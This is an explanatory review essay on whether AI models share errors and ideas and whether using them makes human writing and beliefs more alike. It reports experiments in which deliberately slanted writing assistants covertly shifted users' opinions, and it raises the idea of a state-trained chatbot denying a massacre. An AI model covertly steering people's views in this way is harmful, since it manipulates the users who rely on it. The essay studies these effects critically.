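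In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) provide experimental evidence that pretraining can leave a model with strong preferences. They fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they would test. For four of the topics, the model still favored one image, such as a river for time. They then added a single example for each topic. When the example used the image the model already favored, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's new metaphors. When the example was "time is a sandwich", the model did not learn it, and 48% of its metaphors about time still used a river.

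Fine-tuning can introduce new preferences as well as strengthen old ones, since the model learned an unusual example from only five to seven copies. The experiment also concerns metaphors in one model, not factual errors shared by several. Fortier and colleagues found that an image's frequency in the pretraining text did not by itself predict whether the model would favor it, so although they have good evidence that the preference began in pretraining, they don't have good evidence that any particular text caused it.

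For factual errors, the role of shared text is mostly an inference. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested models from four families on the world's writing systems and found that they made similar errors. It argues that web text must be the cause, because the models differ in almost every other respect. Shared text is a plausible explanation, but the models probably also have similar designs and post-training, and some may have learned from text the others wrote. To isolate the effect of shared text, a researcher would have to change the text and keep everything else the same.

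**Similar post-training.** Developers could also make their models alike by rewarding the same kinds of answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests similar post-training, shared data and shared design as possible reasons why three companies' models make similar forecasting errors, but it does not test any of them. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which fits the post-training explanation but does not establish it.

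In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed two series of models through post-training. Supervised fine-tuning gave the models distinctive habits, such as how they opened a reply. Later stages generally made replies more similar in overall meaning, but increased some differences in wording and layout while reducing others. These measurements don't show whether post-training makes the models' factual errors more alike.

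**Distillation.** A student model may inherit its teacher's mistakes, so it matters which models learned from which. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), reported that an unnamed US official described distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

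If the accusation is correct, some panels of models are less varied than they look. The panel in Liu's study combined Anthropic's Claude with models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. If any of those three had learned from Claude's answers, their agreement with Claude would be weaker evidence than agreement between independently trained models. But we can't tell from a company's use of distillation how many errors its model inherited, since later training on tasks with checkable answers may have corrected some of them. A better test is whether the distilled model repeats its teacher's unusual mistakes more often than other models of the same accuracy do.

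There is only weak evidence that training on chatbot output collected from the web makes models more alike. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that an old OpenAI model, davinci-002, did well on an aspect of style where most newer models failed. The paper suggests this is partly because davinci-002 was the last of the tested models to be trained without AI-written text. But davinci-002 also had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. The best model overall was the pretrained version of LLaMA 3.1, which is newer but also had no instruction tuning. This suggests that post-training is the more important cause of the difference in style.

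If AI-written text were quickly making models the same, different companies' models should have become more alike in recent years. Qiu and colleagues compared 15 models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. The difference between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them. However, the overall meaning of replies became more similar. AI-written text has not made models write more alike in general, though it may still have an effect that developers' own style choices hide.

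### Observations that help separate the explanations

| Observation | If models reached the truth independently | If models share a source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Answers when both models are wrong | Usually differ, unless one wrong answer is especially tempting | Often match |
| Models trained on separate data | Still agree | Agree less |
| Similarity after allowing for accuracy and difficulty | Little remains | Some remains, especially between related models |

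When models agree on a wrong answer, the truth can't explain why. Kim and colleagues' results therefore show that something besides accuracy makes models agree, though tempting wrong options account for some of the agreement. A shared source can also be right, so agreement on right answers isn't necessarily accidental. Goldman's test is whether the models would have agreed just as readily if the source had been wrong.

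Models trained on separate data offer a more direct test of whether they are learning about the world. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven independently developed models that predict how atoms interact. Despite differences in their designs and data, the models organized atoms in strikingly similar ways, including by the trends in the periodic table. The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data* reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found similar convergence in the representations of 59 scientific models. Some of these models process molecules written as strings of characters, while others use atomic positions or protein sequences.

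These results are good evidence that different models can find the same real structure. They are less informative about chatbots, because every accurate set of data about molecules has to reflect the same chemistry, while nothing similar prevents thousands of web pages from repeating a false date. Even two collections of text with no page in common may both contain articles based on the same mistaken press release. The pictures and captions in Huh and colleagues' test were not fully separate either. The computer scientist Alexei Efros told Quanta Magazine that they contained very similar information by design, unlike most of what people encounter in the world.

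Tests that control for model accuracy and question difficulty are the hardest to interpret. With these controls, Tieman and Markou still found a modest link between how models write and which errors they share, which suggests a common cause. But controlling for difficulty can also hide a shared error when every model has learned the same myth. The dispute over calibration is similar, since a correction meant to remove a false trend may remove a real one.

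Researchers can test a suspected cause of shared errors by removing it and checking whether the errors disappear. Ali found no detectable tendency for particular questions to be right or wrong together when one model's answers were drawn independently. This tendency appeared when every question in a test run used the same random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. The test setup had created the shared errors, so changing the training data would not have removed them.

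*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) applied this approach to models from different companies. The models estimated how strongly various factors affect an outcome, for a regression, a formula that predicts the outcome from all the factors together. Across 34 estimates, Claude Opus 4.7's errors had a correlation of 0.96 with Gemini 3 Flash's and 0.97 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's. The two Gemini models' errors had a correlation of 0.99 with each other.

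The researchers suspected that models make similar errors partly because they confuse two statistical relationships. Houses with more rooms usually cost more, but the number of rooms may matter much less among houses with the same floor area. A regression that includes both factors estimates the second relationship, but a model may give the first. When the researchers removed the part of the errors that matched this confusion, the correlation between the models' errors fell on real data with overlapping factors. It persisted in a test with randomized data, so the confusion explains only some of the shared error.

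## Do models converge where there is no single right answer?

Many requests to chatbots have no single correct answer. Hundreds of different replies could satisfy a user who wants a slogan, a gift idea or an essay on nuclear weapons. Agreement among chatbots on such a request can't show that a reply is true, but it matters because it limits epistemic diversity. If every chatbot offers the same few ideas, a user gains little by asking a second one.

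### Metaphors for time

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They compared the replies using an embedding model, a program that represents texts with similar content by similar lists of numbers. Nearly identical replies have a similarity close to 1, while replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

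Individual models repeated themselves. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's 50 replies to a request was above 0.8. Replies from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked to describe some iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

In the best-known test, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the metaphors in two dimensions and found two visible clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

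Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the map is misleading. When they repeated the test with 15 newer models and 12 topics, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation between replies. They also had a language model read the replies of 43 of the original models and note what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the replies, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The models had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, which is at least as concentrated as two clusters would be. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics, so the replies about it exaggerate how uniform the models are in general.

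Their objection to the similarity scores is more serious. Two replies to the same request share a subject, and usually a length and tone, so they score high even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues compared replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs of replies from the same model scored above 0.8, so some convergence within a model remains after the correction. The averages for different models start at 0.71, about the level that two different ideas would produce, so these scores are weaker evidence that models from different companies have the same ideas.

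Jiang and colleagues also had no human replies for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a thousand people might have done so nearly as often as the models did.

### Comparisons with people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. Their main comparison uses seven of the models, each from a different developer. In the alternative uses test, respondents list creative uses for a common object, such as a fork. In forward flow, they start from a given word and keep writing the next word that comes to mind. In the divergent association task, they name ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

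Wenger and Kenett scored each respondent's originality by how far the words were in meaning from the prompt or from one another. They measured variety as the average distance between two respondents' answers.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variety, models | Variety, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
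| Divergent association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were about as original as the people, but the models' answers were much more alike. Suppose five people suggest using a fork as a plant label, a comb, a hook, a paint tool and a bookmark, while five chatbots all suggest a wind chime. The wind chime may be as original as any of the people's ideas, but the chatbots have produced only one idea between them, compared with the people's five.

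Some of the gap came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses, the gap shrank by about half, with models scoring 0.708 and people 0.850. Telling the models to be as novel and bold as possible, and promising them $200 for the highest score, raised their variety on the alternative uses test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the people's 0.738. Schaeffer and colleagues had similar results with metaphors. Their most effective rewordings of the prompt cut the most common idea's share of the classifiable replies from 48% to about 35%, but did not reliably increase the number of different ideas.

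Using models from different companies barely increased variety. Five models from Meta's Llama family scored 0.441 for variety, compared with 0.445 for the seven unrelated models, although with so few models the test could have missed a modest difference.

The pattern also appears outside English. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with volunteers who answered the same 390 prompts in 13 languages. Replies from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for replies from two people. Models were more alike than people in every language except Basque, which was among the three languages the models translated into worst. Two replies from the same model had a similarity of 0.857, so a user who wants variety will get more of it by switching models than by asking the same one again.

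The models' replies were about four times as long as the people's, which could make them look more alike. Davey and colleagues checked for this by shortening the replies, but only when comparing replies from the same model. Length may therefore explain part of why different models' replies were more alike than different people's.

Parikh's one-word census avoids the problems of length and similarity scores. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. Models that avoided the most common answer mostly chose the same alternative. When asked for a condiment, for example, 91% of the answers other than "ketchup" were "mustard". The favorite answer received 63% of the answers on average. It would have received 12% if the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text, so they were not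 simply repeating common words. Nobody has yet compared models with people in this way on the river metaphor, but the models do have a narrower range than people on simpler requests.

### Counting distinct claims

A lack of variety in facts is a more serious problem than a lack of variety in metaphors, because if chatbots tell everyone the same few things about a subject, people may never learn the rest. Similarity scores measure this poorly because they can miss differences in meaning. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, point out that the embedding model Wenger and Kenett used gives a similarity of 0.94 between the claim that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the claim that he is not.

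Wright and colleagues counted claims instead. They tested 27 models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT) on 155 topics, including the Berlin Wall, nuclear weapons and K-pop. For each topic:

1. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests, adapted from real chats.
2. Another language model split the answers into single claims, about 70 million across the whole study.
3. A program put two claims in the same group if each implied the other.
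4. The researchers calculated the effective number of claims, meaning how many equally common claims would be as diverse as the ones they found.

If p is the share of claims that belong to each group, the effective number is:

e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p

Four equally common claims have an effective number of 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, the effective number is 2.6, because a reader will mostly see the same claim. Rare claims take longer to turn up in a more varied source, so the researchers also trimmed the samples until they were similarly complete.

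For comparison, they extracted claims from the first 40 suitable pages that Google returned for each topic. These pages had an average of 3,110 effective claims, more than any model. GPT-5, the most varied model, had 2,621, or 15.7% fewer. Wright and colleagues put the shortfall at 18.6%, and the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) puts it at 18.7%, but these figures are the search results' lead over GPT-5 as a percentage of GPT-5's total. Against only the first 20 pages, GPT-5 and the best models with access to search results were about as varied as the search results.

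Most models did far worse than GPT-5. Without search results, the average was about 940 effective claims. Retrieval, or giving a model relevant passages from the web before it answers, added about 660. Compared with medium-sized models, small models produced about 220 more effective claims and large models about 190 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize more and so return to the most likely claims. Davey and colleagues similarly found that the better a model translated into a language, the less varied its replies in that language were.

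More variety isn't necessarily better, because this measure doesn't check whether claims are true or useful. A small model could score higher than a large one because it makes more things up. The comparison with search also uses 200 chatbot answers and 40 web pages, while most people would read only one or two of either. It shows which source offers more variety, but not how much a typical user learns from it.

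Models from different families made quite different sets of claims, so asking several of them about a topic may broaden what a user learns, though some gaps may remain. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about eight countries with the English and local-language editions of Wikipedia. The claims reflected the English edition significantly more for five countries and the local-language edition significantly more for none.

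### Are newer models more alike?

In three of the four families that Wright and colleagues tested, newer models generally made more varied claims. The largest gains were in Gemma 3 and GPT-5, both from 2025, while the Qwen models barely changed.

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, seem to have found that models' answers are becoming more similar. They tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, and compared models from different companies released around the same time. On the alternative uses test, the average distance between two models' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

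The two results are compatible because Wright and colleagues measured variety within each model, while Patel and colleagues measured differences between models. Suppose two older chatbots each suggest only two party themes, with no overlap, and their successors both suggest the same ten. The newer chatbots are each more varied than the older ones, but they are also more alike.

The decline on the alternative uses test may also partly reflect the length and layout of the answers. Patel and colleagues compared each model's whole list of uses as a single text without controlling for length, so the distance would shrink if newer models wrote lists of more similar length or layout. Parikh studied one-word answers, which have no layout, and found no overall trend across releases after controlling for whether each model was a developer's top product or a cheaper version. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen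 models became more conventional over time, while the latest generation of Claude became less so. The evidence that models are growing more alike is therefore stronger for some tasks and developers than for models in general.

### Policies that models leave out

Counting ideas doesn't show which ones are missing. *Narrowing the Horizon* looked for the missing ideas by comparing eight families of open-weight models before and after post-training. The researchers gave each model 64 versions of a request for a good solution to climate change, collected 50 answers to each version, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics.

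Post-training shifted the models' answers toward technical solutions. In one example, a pretrained Gemma model called for a "social and environmental transformation", while the post-trained version recommended renewable energy and carbon capture. In the larger post-trained models, the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high as in the pretrained ones. If a pretrained model mentioned it in 10% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to 83%. Post-trained models were less likely to mention social and political change, alternative economic systems or nuclear energy, although fast, low-cost models from leading developers, such as GPT-5-Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, mentioned nuclear energy much more often.

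The researchers consider this a bias toward technical fixes over systemic change. Their second test, on poverty and homelessness, had less clear results. Post-training multiplied the odds of mentioning job retraining by 11 and universal basic income by 27, and reduced the odds of mentioning reforms to landlordship by a factor of 22 and pension reform by a factor of 27. The models share a short list of familiar proposals, but they are not simply favoring existing policies, since universal basic income would be a much larger change than most pension reforms.

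The wording of the requests probably shortened that list. A typical request asked for the best approach in a single sentence, which leaves room for only one or two ideas. A user who asked for ten options might see some of the missing ideas. Some narrowing is also reasonable, since renewable energy is a good answer to the question. Narrowing does harm when a policymaker concludes that experts have rejected an idea because several chatbots left it out.

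### Political and national differences

On political questions, models can differ considerably. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) had a range of popular models describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and analyzed the moral judgments in the descriptions. Models from different parts of the world judged the figures differently. American models also differed significantly from one another over progressive values, and Chinese models divided into those with an international focus and those with a domestic one.

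The study concludes that a model's ideology appears to reflect its creators' worldview. But the same model also made different judgments in different languages, which its developer's identity alone can't explain. The text available in each language may matter too. Two people who use the same chatbot, one in Arabic and one in English, may get different impressions of a politician without knowing it.

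Other studies disagree about how far models share values. Parikh cites a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, on which models ranked options almost identically when they had to choose between them. Wenger and Kenett cite a study of ten models from four families that found little similarity in their biases. The choice of questions could explain the difference. Two models may both rank saving a life above saving a car, and hundreds of similar comparisons would make their values look the same even if they disagreed about politicians.

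### Is disagreement between models better?

Variety is useful when people want different things. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of replies to open-ended requests, and the raters often disagreed. A single standard reply would therefore leave many users with one they like less. Automated judges, which developers use in post-training, matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed or when the replies were of similar quality. Some of that drop is expected, because replies with nearly the same average rating leave little difference to predict.

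Disagreement can also show users that a question is contested. Someone who sees one chatbot praise a politician and another criticize the same person learns that judgments differ, while two matching replies might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. This only helps people who consult more than one system, and Davey and colleagues assume that most people use the same one. Disagreement can also mislead people. If a government had a chatbot trained to deny a well-documented massacre, its disagreement with other chatbots would make a settled fact look open to debate. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* warns of this kind of political use.

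The main drawback of variety is that people can choose the system that tells them what they want to hear. Suppose a user holds a mistaken belief about a yes/no question, and each chatbot is right 80% of the time. If there is only one chatbot, or four that always agree, the user has a 20% chance of finding support for the mistake. With four independent chatbots, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A user who reads all four answers is much better off, because at least three will contradict the mistake 82% of the time.

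There is more evidence that models differ than there is about how users respond to those differences. The study of political figures found ideological differences in models' answers but didn't measure which models users choose. *Narrowing the Horizon* cites earlier work suggesting that personalized AI systems can lead people into echo chambers, where they meet even fewer views than a standard model would offer. Divergence could therefore harm even people who never look for an agreeable chatbot, because the system would adapt to them.

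## Does using AI make people's beliefs more alike?

People who write with the same AI system produce more similar text, and a slanted system can shift their opinions. The evidence that their opinions become more alike is much weaker. Suppose one neighbor supports a planned road and another opposes it, and each asks a chatbot to polish a letter to the council. If both letters come back opening with the same phrase, their wording has converged. If both now discuss only traffic, and have lost one neighbor's point about wildlife and the other's about local shops, their ideas have converged. The neighbors' beliefs have converged only if they now disagree less about whether to build the road.

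### Wording and ideas

The evidence is strongest for wording. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analyzed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, which Sourati also co-wrote, describes earlier work in which models polished Reddit posts, news articles and personal essays. Polishing made it harder to infer the author's politics, personality, gender and age from the text. It can therefore obscure who wrote a text without changing the opinions in it.

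Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write three short texts in English about their favorite food, public figure and festival, and a fourth asking their boss for two weeks' leave. While writing, 65 of the 118 saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key.

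Agarwal and colleagues scored similarity with an embedding model. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. (Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.) Texts also became more alike within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans. Suggestions moved Indians' texts 0.22 standard deviations toward unassisted American writing, but moved Americans' texts only 0.12 toward unassisted Indian writing.

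These results are less certain than the significance tests imply. The main test treats nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent evidence, but they come from only 118 people, each of whom appears in many pairs. Some of the similarity also comes directly from the model, which supplied 53% of the characters in the Indians' assisted texts and 42% in the Americans'. The experiment didn't test whether people kept writing more alike after the suggestions stopped.

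The effect went beyond the choice of topic. Agarwal and colleagues trained a program to tell Indian writers from American ones. On the emails to a boss, which mention no festivals or dishes, it was right 83% of the time when people wrote without AI suggestions and 60% when they wrote with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails.

The evidence on ideas is more mixed. One Indian participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while one with suggestions wrote about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". But the suggestions had little clear effect on which favorites people chose. The model's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, yet 13.9% of Indians with suggestions chose it, as did 12.5% of those without. Its first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi. Three of the 36 Indians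 with suggestions named sushi and none of the 24 without did, but this could easily be chance. If three of the 60 would have named sushi anyway, there was a 21% chance that all three would be in the group with suggestions.

Experiments on creative tasks provide better evidence. According to *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, people who had help from ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, but different people's ideas were more similar. We would expect this if people adopt suggestions from models that offer only a narrow range. But people can list an idea without believing it, so these experiments provide little evidence about beliefs.

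### Opinionated autocomplete

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model's suggestions change writers' views in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They had 1,506 Americans write a post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. A second saw suggestions from a version of GPT-3 with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good, and a third saw suggestions arguing that it is bad.

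Each assistant shifted the opinions in people's posts by about 0.5 standard deviations. In a survey afterward, 45% of participants who had used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted answers by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. The assistants thus changed what people said they believed less than half as much as what they wrote, so anyone who judged their opinions by their posts would have overestimated the change.

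Most participants did not notice the slant. Of those whose views the assistant supported, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views it contradicted.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts in two later experiments, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. AI suggestions that favored testing moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote without suggestions. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading a list of the same arguments before writing had a weaker effect.

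In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. People who saw slanted suggestions moved toward the assistant's position, and those who wrote alone did not. Warning people about the slant, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. Four of the six researchers had also worked on the social media experiment, so the two experiments support each other less than experiments by separate groups would.

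Nobody has shown that these shifts last. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people in the same session, which took about six minutes on average. In *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 刘 (2026) reports that the influence still appeared in surveys weeks later. But according to Dolan, the several weeks passed between the first survey and the writing task, and the researchers measured only short-term effects afterward.

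Both teams also made their assistants one-sided on purpose. Jakesch and colleagues had people rate a sample of the suggestions, and the raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences argued for the assigned side. An ordinary writing assistant is probably less one-sided on most subjects, so it would probably shift opinions less.

### A shift in opinion is not a narrowing

The abstract of the later experiments, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, describes people's attitudes as converging toward the AI's position. This means that their average opinion moved closer to the assistant's, which can happen without their opinions becoming more alike. If four people rate a policy 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale and an assistant moves each of them up by half a point, their average rises from 2.5 to 3, but they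 disagree as much as before. Jakesch and colleagues compared average opinions and did not test whether the range of opinions narrowed.

Using different assistants can move people's opinions further apart. In the social media experiment, the two assisted groups ended up about 0.41 standard deviations apart. If half a population used each assistant, and opinions within each half stayed as varied as before, the overall variance of opinion would rise by about 4%.

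A shift in the same direction can still matter a great deal. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points out that many people using the same biased model could sway a whole population's position on a policy. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations would turn a 50–50 vote into about 59–41. Opinions would vary as much as before, but they would all contain the same error, which averaging could not remove.

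Whether people's opinions become more alike also depends on their initial opinions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the system disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed.

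Suppose 100 people who respond this way are evenly split between "happy" and "sad" over a set of faces, and the system tells all of them "sad". About 16 of the 50 who said "happy" would switch, leaving 66 who say "sad" and 34 who say "happy". The chance that two people picked at random agree would rise from 50% to 55%. But if 80 of the 100 had said "happy", about 26 would switch, leaving 54 who say "happy" and 46 who say "sad". The chance that two people agree would fall from 68% to 50%, so a system that contradicts the majority would at first make people disagree more. If they kept seeing the same answer and a third of those who still disagreed switched each time, only about 24 would say "happy" after three rounds, and the group would be moving toward agreement with the system. An experiment that measures opinions only once, after a single session, could therefore miss convergence that repeated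 use would produce.

### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro looked for such effects outside the laboratory, on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The first of the paper's three studies tests whether models make similar forecasting errors, and the other two test whether people have picked up those errors.

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. A forecast's error was the probability it gave minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation between two models' errors, averaged across the pairs, was 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three models are in effect a single forecaster.

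However, this way of measuring error produces a high correlation even between forecasts that contain no information. When an event happens, every forecast below 100% is too low, and when it doesn't, every forecast above 0% is too high. Any two forecasters will therefore tend to be wrong in the same direction. If two people ignore the questions and pick their forecasts at random, the correlation between their errors is:

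variance of outcomes / (variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts)

If half the events happen, the variance of the outcomes is 0.25. If each person is equally likely to pick any number between 0 and 1, the variance of the forecasts is 1/12, or about 0.083. Two people whose forecasts are unrelated would then have an error correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083), or 0.75, which is almost the same as the models' 0.77.

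The models' errors may still have a common source, since their forecasts were much better than random. A fairer test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not. This holds the truth fixed, as the definition of independence requires, and would give about zero for the two random forecasters. Until someone does this, the 0.77 isn't comparable with the 0.391 that Kohli measured by marking answers right or wrong. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters from earlier research, but this is fair only if that research also measured errors against yes/no outcomes.

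**Did the errors spread to people?** The second study used 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022. For each, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after February 1, 2023. The community's forecasts tended to move toward the models' (a correlation of 0.20). But people move toward the truth as they learn more about an event, and so toward any model that is often right.

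After allowing for this, Spiro found no clear influence. When the models' forecast was 10 percentage points higher than the community's, the community's forecast rose by an extra 0.23 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.73. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it was real. Spiro estimates that detecting it reliably would take about 500 questions, but the uncertainty reported in the paper implies that it would take about 1,300.

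The timing is a bigger problem than the number of questions. Forecasters could make their second forecast as early as two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few of them can have relied on it much. Spiro also collected the AI forecasts in 2025, from models that did not exist in February 2023. The result is therefore very weak evidence of how AI influences forecasters now.

Spiro also found that the variance of the community's forecasts had not changed. This variance measures how much the community's forecast differs from one question to the next, so it doesn't directly test whether opinions narrowed. If forecasters had gone from sharp disagreement to complete agreement on every question, while the middle forecast for each question stayed the same, the variance would not have changed.

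**Where did the errors come from?** The third study compared people's and models' average errors on five topics. Before ChatGPT, the two were strongly correlated, at 0.87. On technology, for example, both people and models overestimated the probability of events by 25 percentage points. If people were absorbing the models' errors, the correlation should have risen after ChatGPT, but it fell to −0.28. Spiro concludes that the models had learned biases that people already had, and might now reinforce those biases by appearing to confirm them.

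This is plausible, since the models learned from what people wrote, but the evidence is thin. The technology figure before ChatGPT rests on only 16 questions, and without that topic the correlation falls from 0.87 to 0.55. The change after ChatGPT could easily be due to chance. People and models were also judged against the same outcomes, so if unusually few of the technology events happened, for reasons nobody could have foreseen, both would appear biased in the same direction.

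Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy these models, because the community's forecasts were more accurate. Spiro compared them by Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The community scored 0.084 and the best model 0.161.

AI forecasters had improved a lot by autumn 2026. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. Forecasters now have good reason to move their forecasts toward an AI system's.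 If they do, their forecasts will probably become more alike, partly because they will be more accurate.

### Do people discount sources that depend on one another?

People could protect themselves from shared errors by giving less weight to sources that depend on one another. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch tested whether people do this. They asked 465 participants to imagine investigating a warehouse fire that an expert named Eric had concluded was arson. Participants could then choose a second opinion from Robert, who had read Eric's report, or from Jimmy, who had not.

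Participants generally preferred to hear from Jimmy. The preference was weaker when Robert and Jimmy both worked for different companies from Eric and examined different evidence, and many participants then considered the two reports equally valuable. But when participants saw the reports, Jimmy's changed their beliefs about the fire no more than Robert's did. People recognized the greater value of an independent source when choosing whom to hear from, but not when deciding what to believe. Madsen and colleagues suggest that the study's design may be partly responsible, because everyone read both reports and had to judge Jimmy's as if they had not seen Robert's.

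If people treat chatbots the same way, they may prefer a panel of varied chatbots but put too much trust in a panel of similar ones. The cat owner who mistook two chatbots with an error correlation of 0.6 for independent ones would be 94% confident in their shared answer instead of 84%.

Chatbot users may find it even harder to make this correction, because nobody tells them which model learned from which. But some may distrust all chatbots equally and give a second one no weight. The experiments on writing suggestions and faces do not show how people respond when several AI systems agree, because each participant dealt with only one.

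### Does culture resist?

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* argues that AI narrows perspectives and reasoning as well as language. Schools, books and search engines also spread common ideas, but people have to absorb and apply those ideas themselves, which changes the ideas. A chatbot can supply both the finished reasoning and the wording. People then publish the result, developers train new models on it, and common patterns become more common.

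People who never use AI may feel the effect too. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Sourati told Grimmett that someone surrounded by people who think and speak a certain way would feel pressure to do the same, because it would seem more credible or acceptable.

Sourati and colleagues accept that some standardization is useful. It makes coordination easier, and a standard style can protect writers from prejudice against their dialect. Their evidence is weaker for thought than for wording. For opinions, they rely mainly on the experiment with slanted suggestions about social media. For reasoning, much of the evidence is about models rather than people. In one test, for example, instructions to reason step by step made GPT-4o four times slower to learn the exceptions to a rule. The researchers list the long-term effects on people's thinking as an open question.

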